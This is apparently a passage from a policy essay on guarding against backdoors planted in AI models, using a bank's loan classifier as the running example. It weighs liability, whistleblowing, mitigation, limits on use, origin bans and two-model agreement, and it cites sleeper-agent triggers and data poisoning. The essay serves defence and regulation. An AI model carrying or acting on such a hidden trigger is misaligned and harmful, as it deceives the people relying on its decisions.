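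EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so the bank would have to use its contract with Snoogle to recover its losses on bad loans. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require their AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. That would help if a supplier went bankrupt, although insurers have little experience on which to base a price for the risk of hidden backdoors.

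Whistleblower protection works against planters who need help. If six people know about a backdoor and each has a 2 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of a report within five years is about 45 percent. With two people it is 18 percent, and with a lone planter it is zero. At the profit and fine assumed earlier for Snoogle, a 13 percent chance of being caught was enough to make the scheme unprofitable. Joint approval of changes makes whistleblower protection more effective by forcing a planter to involve or deceive somebody else. The 2 percent is an assumption, and people who share the profits are less likely to report.

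A whistleblower who has the backdoor key can offer unusually strong proof of the backdoor, for example by making a trigger for any application a judge chooses. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to protect employees who take a key to a regulator, even if the company calls the key a trade secret.

Paying for such reports would encourage more of them. Level 4 of the AVERI proposal includes rewards for people who report stolen models or unrecorded computing. A reward for backdoor keys would need more care, because an employee could plant a backdoor and then claim the reward for reporting it. The custody log would help investigators find out who planted it.

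### A duty to mitigate

A duty to mitigate would require whoever uses a model to make any backdoor it might contain harmless, even if no one suspects one. It is the only proposal here that works against every kind of attacker who could plant one, within the limits of the mitigation method. The bank could then claim, for example, that small changes to an application have little effect on its decisions. The duty should fall on the bank because Snoogle could leave its own backdoor in place if it did the mitigation.

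The computing cost depends heavily on the model. If the bank averages the classifier's decisions over 100 noisy copies of each application, 50,000 applications a year require 5 million classifications, which a small classifier can handle easily. Running a large language model 100 times for every request would be far too expensive for most uses.

For language models, lawmakers could require only "appropriate" mitigation, since no method is proven to remove backdoors. Companies might then briefly fine-tune a model and record that they did, without learning whether it worked. A regulator could instead ask them to measure how well their method works on test models with known backdoors. A good result would show that the method removes the kinds of backdoors tested, but the regulator would have to keep changing the tests so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

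### Limits on use

Another approach is to assume that a model may have a backdoor and restrict where people use it. The claim is then that the system around the model would limit the harm a hidden behavior could cause. A bank might let a model of unproven origin summarize internal policies on an isolated computer, but not approve loans or write code for its payment system.

The most important factors in drawing that line are whether outsiders can put text or pictures in front of the model and what the model can do without a person's approval. Outside input matters because most people who plant a hidden behavior need to deliver a trigger. A loan classifier reads applications from the public, and a coding agent may read any web page. Isolating the model from outsiders is not a complete defense, because a trigger could occur without anyone delivering it, like the year 2024 in the sleeper agent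 experiments.

Governments have mostly restricted AI models by country of origin. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but it doesn't restrict private use (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and national security systems are exempt (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026). A broader bill would bar executive agencies from using any Chinese model, with exemptions for purposes such as research (ThePrint, *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’*).

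Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary to extend the restrictions to government contractors. Cotton argued that open-weight Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances." Research on inspection supports his point about auditing, but that point also applies to American models, and an outsider who poisons public web pages can affect models developed in any country.

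A government may still have good reasons to distrust a supplier that answers to a rival state. Several of the other proposals in this section would not work there, because the government can't question the supplier's staff, enforce a sworn statement or collect damages. A rule based on whether those safeguards are available would be more precise than one based on nationality. Under such a rule, an anonymous American model with no training records would also count as unproven, and a foreign developer could qualify by accepting a witness.

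### Tracing a renamed model

Any limit based on origin depends on knowing which model a product contains. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The committees compare this with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later provided $5 billion to replace. A renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, and replacing it can also take months.

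The Trump administration has considered making companies publish their use of Chinese models on their websites, to discourage such use through publicity rather than a ban. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Officials have also discussed an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*. These hosts may be easier to regulate than thousands of customers because they know which weights are on their servers. A complete ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

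White House purchasing guidance already requires suppliers to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a language model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that models acquired under free open-source licenses are exempt. The exemption leaves out the models whose history is often hardest to trace. Brundage and colleagues would go further and make audits a condition of government contracts, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense.

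### Requiring two models to agree

A purchasing rule could also require two models from different suppliers. The bank would approve a loan automatically only if both classifiers approved it. If each has a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both do is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Even then, a customer would need one application that triggered both backdoors, which two unconnected planters would be unlikely to arrange.

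The calculation fails if the suppliers share a source, such as a data set or a base model that both adapted. Let *q* be the chance that the shared source gives both models a backdoor. If each supplier's total risk is still 1 percent, and the rest of it is independent, the chance that both models have a backdoor is

*q* + (0.01 − *q*)² / (1 − *q*).

| Part of each supplier's 1 percent risk that is shared | Chance that both models have a backdoor |
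|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One hundredth | About 1 in 5,000 |
| One tenth | About 1 in 925 |
| Half | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the two models share only a hundredth of their risk, the chance that both have a backdoor doubles. If the backdoor came from the shared source, the same trigger would probably work on both models, so the bank would also lose its second protection.

Models from different suppliers often share sources. Two companies may both have adapted Qwen under different brands, and most language models were trained on Wikipedia. Models with different origins can also share data generated by a third model, and Draganov and colleagues found that such data could pass a preference from one company's model to another's. The bank therefore can't judge the value of a second supplier unless both suppliers disclose their base models and main data sources.

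Disagreements also cost money. If each classifier is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18 percent of applications, or 9,000 out of 50,000 a year. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the number of disagreements but also weakens the check. The bank should have a person decide the disputed applications. If it refused them all, a backdoor in one model would be enough to deny loans to a particular customer.

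For language models, the bank would also need a way to tell whether two differently worded answers agree. Short decisions or numbers are easy to compare, but comparing two long programs may require a third model, which could itself have a backdoor.

### Small and open developers

The cheapest audit in the AVERI proposal would cost more than many small developers earn from a model. The proposal's estimates are for the most advanced companies, and auditing a loan classifier should cost much less, but fixed costs still favor large firms. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors have also asked for changes to a federal purchasing rule for language models. If only a few suppliers could afford to comply, buyers would find it harder to get two independent models.

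Strict liability would be especially hard on people who publish models for free, since they have no sales revenue to pay for insurance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says that open-weight models lower the cost of AI in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Open weights also help people find backdoors, since anyone can scan them and a buyer can keep an unchanged copy to test when better methods are available. It therefore makes sense to put most duties on the company that uses an open model for a sensitive purpose. The White House's voluntary testing framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

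The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers release more capable models openly only after showing that the risks are manageable, partly because nobody can recall weights after release. Models with backdoors couldn't be recalled either, but release tests based on a model's capabilities would not find the backdoors. For small developers, a better minimum would be to keep the random seed, name the base model and publish hashes of the data, code and weights. This costs almost nothing, and a buyer with a sensitive use could pay to have the training witnessed or rerun.

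### What somebody still has to disclose

Nearly all of these rules need some disclosure, though often to one buyer, auditor or court rather than to the public.

| Rule | Planters it works against | Disclosure it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded custody | Lone insiders and intruders | The log, to a buyer or regulator |
| Witness or rerun | A developer who tampers with training | Data, code and seed, at least for the parts checked |
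| Deeper audits | Careless planters; dishonest developers only at the highest levels | Weights, data, code and access to staff |
| Sworn statements, liability and whistleblowing | People with accomplices or something to lose | Facts about the training; evidence after harm |
| Mitigation | Any planter, within the method's limits | Almost nothing about the model, but knowledge of the task |
| Limits on use | Any planter whose model the rule covers | The model's origin, including its base model |
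| Two models | A planter who reached only one supplier | Both suppliers' base models and main data sources |

Much of this information exists only if somebody records it during training.
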